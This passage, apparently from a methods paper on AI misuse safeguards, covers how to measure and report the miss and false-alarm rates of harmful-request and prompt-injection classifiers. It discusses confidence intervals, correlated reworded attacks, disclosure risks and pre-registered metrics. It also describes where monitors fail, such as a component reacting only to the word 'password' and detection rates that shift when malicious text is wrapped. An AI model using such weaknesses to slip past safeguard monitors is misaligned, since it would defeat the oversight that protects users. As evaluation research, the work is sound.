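*BioFirewall* shows how an automatically computed interval can understate uncertainty. Two of its models raised no false alarms, one on 63 benign items and the other on 82, and the paper prints a 95% interval of 0 to 0 for both. The method draws new samples from the observed results, so if those results contain no false alarms, the new samples can't either. By the rule of 3, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as 4.8% and 3.7%.

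When a test produces errors, the rule of 30 applies. With at least 30 errors in independent trials, an evaluator can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. For example, 30 errors in 3,000 trials give a rate of 1% and a range from 0.7% to 1.3%. Being within 10% of the measured rate takes about 260 errors, and being within 50% takes 11. In the invented example, the 99 false alarms from blocking the high band satisfy the rule, but stage one's 15 misses don't. At the same miss rate, the developer would need 200 harmful conversations instead of 100 to expect 30 misses.

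A test also can't measure a rate in steps smaller than one case, so with 200 benign cases the false-alarm rate moves in steps of 0.5 percentage points. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), which checks published results for intrusion detectors, warns against treating this step as a confidence limit. It adds that when the upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is above a target such as 0.1%, the test has failed to show that the detector meets the target, but has not proved that the detector misses it.

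Both rules assume independent trials, and ten rewordings of one harmful request are not independent. A classifier that recognizes one version will probably recognize most of the others. Mansfield and Wayman make the same point about people: ten samples from each of a hundred volunteers are worth less than one sample from each of a thousand. Their variance formula carries over directly. For n requests with m rewordings each, an average miss rate ρ, and a variance σ² in the miss rate between requests,

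variance of the measured rate = σ²/n + (ρ(1 − ρ) − σ²)/(mn)

Suppose a classifier is tested on ten rewordings of each of 100 requests and misses 15% of them. If the results for different rewordings are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. If the classifier always catches or misses all ten versions of a request together, the margin is 7 points, the same as with one version per request. Likewise, 300 error-free results from ten versions of each of 30 requests might show only that the error rate is below about 10%, rather than below 1%.

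Many of the 5,000 CASCADE records are copies or wrapped versions of others, so they form at most 1,286 independent groups. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recalculated their intervals by resampling whole groups. For the standalone rule engine, the interval for the false-alarm rate widened from 5.0–7.4% to 4.0–8.2%, about as wide as it would be with a third as many independent records.

Variants can also shift the rate itself. CASCADE flagged 86.0% of malicious texts when they stood alone and 98.0% when the same texts were in wrappers. On distinct texts without wrappers, its recall was 85.8% and its false-alarm rate 21.1%, compared with 94.8% and 11.7% on the full set. An interval calculated from the full set would not have revealed this difference. Mansfield and Wayman advise recruiting as many different volunteers as practical before collecting more samples from each. An evaluator with a limited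 budget should therefore collect as many distinct texts as practical before adding variants of each.

### What existing guidance asks for

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out five principles that form a general step-by-step plan for testing safeguards, and includes a template for developers. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The proposed curves could supply the evidence for one step of such an argument, such as the claim that a monitor stops most harmful requests, but they can't show how much harm the remaining requests would cause.

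Biometric testers and individual researchers have made more specific requests, and some evaluations already follow part of the proposal.

| Proposed item | Closest existing guidance or practice |
|---|---|
| Miss rate against false-alarm rate | ISO/IEC recommends the plot and requires the thresholds |
| Misses against escalation rate | ISO/IEC recommends the two matching rates for database searches |
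| Generalised risk against coverage | Traub and colleagues propose it for comparing methods |
| Outcomes of deferred cases | Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend the share of cases in each final state, the referral rate and the precision of blocks |
| Undecided sets | Skalse and colleagues report set size beside set coverage |
| Success by number of attempts | BrowseSafe++ reports success on the first attempt and on any attempt |

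Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out that developers could report the outcomes of deferred cases from data they already hold. They also derive a ten-item reporting checklist from their audit. It would meet a need, because only three of the six comparable defences they surveyed came with a usable false-alarm rate.

The six curves should also be published with a record of the scoring rules, such as the full scoring configuration that Khan and Hadfield-Menell ask for. Jiang recommends a "version card" for the scoring code and a log of every run, so that others can rescore old results when the code changes. In the robot benchmark, 26 of 30 leaderboard entries were consistent with the older, faulty code, and nobody could correct them from the published averages alone. Any evaluation that uses an automated judge also risks publishing faulty scores that others can't correct.

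### Objections to disclosure

The first disclosure requires only the error rates at the threshold. The threshold's raw score can stay private, since publishing it might help attackers. An attacker who knows that the overall miss rate is 25% learns little more than a few dozen attempts would reveal. The concern about helping attackers is much stronger for miss rates broken down by type of attack, as with OpenAI's internal report.

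Companies also treat traffic data as confidential. Escalation and deferral rates are percentages, so they don't reveal how many users a company has. The percentage of traffic that is harmful may be more sensitive, and the developer may not know it. A rounded figure or a range would be enough for most readers, since an escalation rate of "5% to 6%" lets them calculate the random baseline to within a percentage point.

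The shortage of harmful examples is a harder problem. At a true miss rate of 1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent harmful cases to expect the 30 misses that the rule of 30 requires. For rare and dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, a test set of that size may not exist. The developer can then publish fewer points with wide intervals, or only an upper limit on the miss rate. Either would look less impressive than a bare percentage from the same small sample, which is just as uncertain.

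Disputed labels limit what the curves can show at low error rates. If 0.5% of the cases labelled benign are harmful, a perfect classifier will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The logarithmic axis magnifies differences between curves at rates below 0.5%, but these may reflect the labels more than the classifiers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of CASCADE's apparent false alarms, chosen at random, and one was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. A separate curve for the cases the labellers agreed on would help, but it shouldn't appear alone, because those cases tend to be easier and the curve will usually look better.

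A developer can resolve some of these conflicts by giving the details to an outside evaluator in confidence. The developer would publish the overall curves and send the evaluator the classifier's decision on every test case, the raw thresholds and the breakdown by type of attack. The evaluator would recalculate the published rates and state publicly whether the results match.

Access to individual decisions matters because a confidential summary can repeat the developer's mistakes. According to CASCADE's documentation, a component meant to check outputs had flagged nothing. But the individual records showed that this component was responsible for all 23 blocked benign requests in the version without the language model. It had been reading the start of each request and reacting to words such as "password". An evaluator who received only error rates and a description of the system could not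 have discovered this.

Confidential review requires the public to trust an evaluator who may depend on the developer for continued access, and it prevents outside researchers from checking the breakdown. For these reasons, confidentiality is easier to justify for miss rates by type of attack than for an overall false-alarm rate.

### A single number, fixed in advance

Many readers will still want one number, and a buyer comparing 20 classifiers can't study 120 curves. The developer could report the end-to-end miss rate at a stated false-alarm rate, such as 1%, or an average penalty per case, with a weight for each kind of error. Either can be a fair summary if the developer chooses it before seeing the results.

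The invented example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the developer is deciding whether to send the middle band to the reviewer, which leaves 25 misses and 144 false alarms, or block it outright, which leaves 15 misses and 990 false alarms.

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Average cost with review | Average cost with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| 100 | 0.264 | 0.249 |

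Review does much better than blocking at the lower weight but slightly worse at the higher one, even before counting the reviewer's time. A developer who chooses the weight after the test can therefore choose which method looks better.

To prevent this, the developer could file a short plan with the evaluator before the test, stating the metric, the weights, the source of the threshold, the unit of counting and the treatment of deferred cases. A developer who wants to keep the plan private until the results are out can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. Jiang did this with predictions about new robot runs. The weights may not suit every operator, so the curves should be available beside the number for those who would choose different weights.
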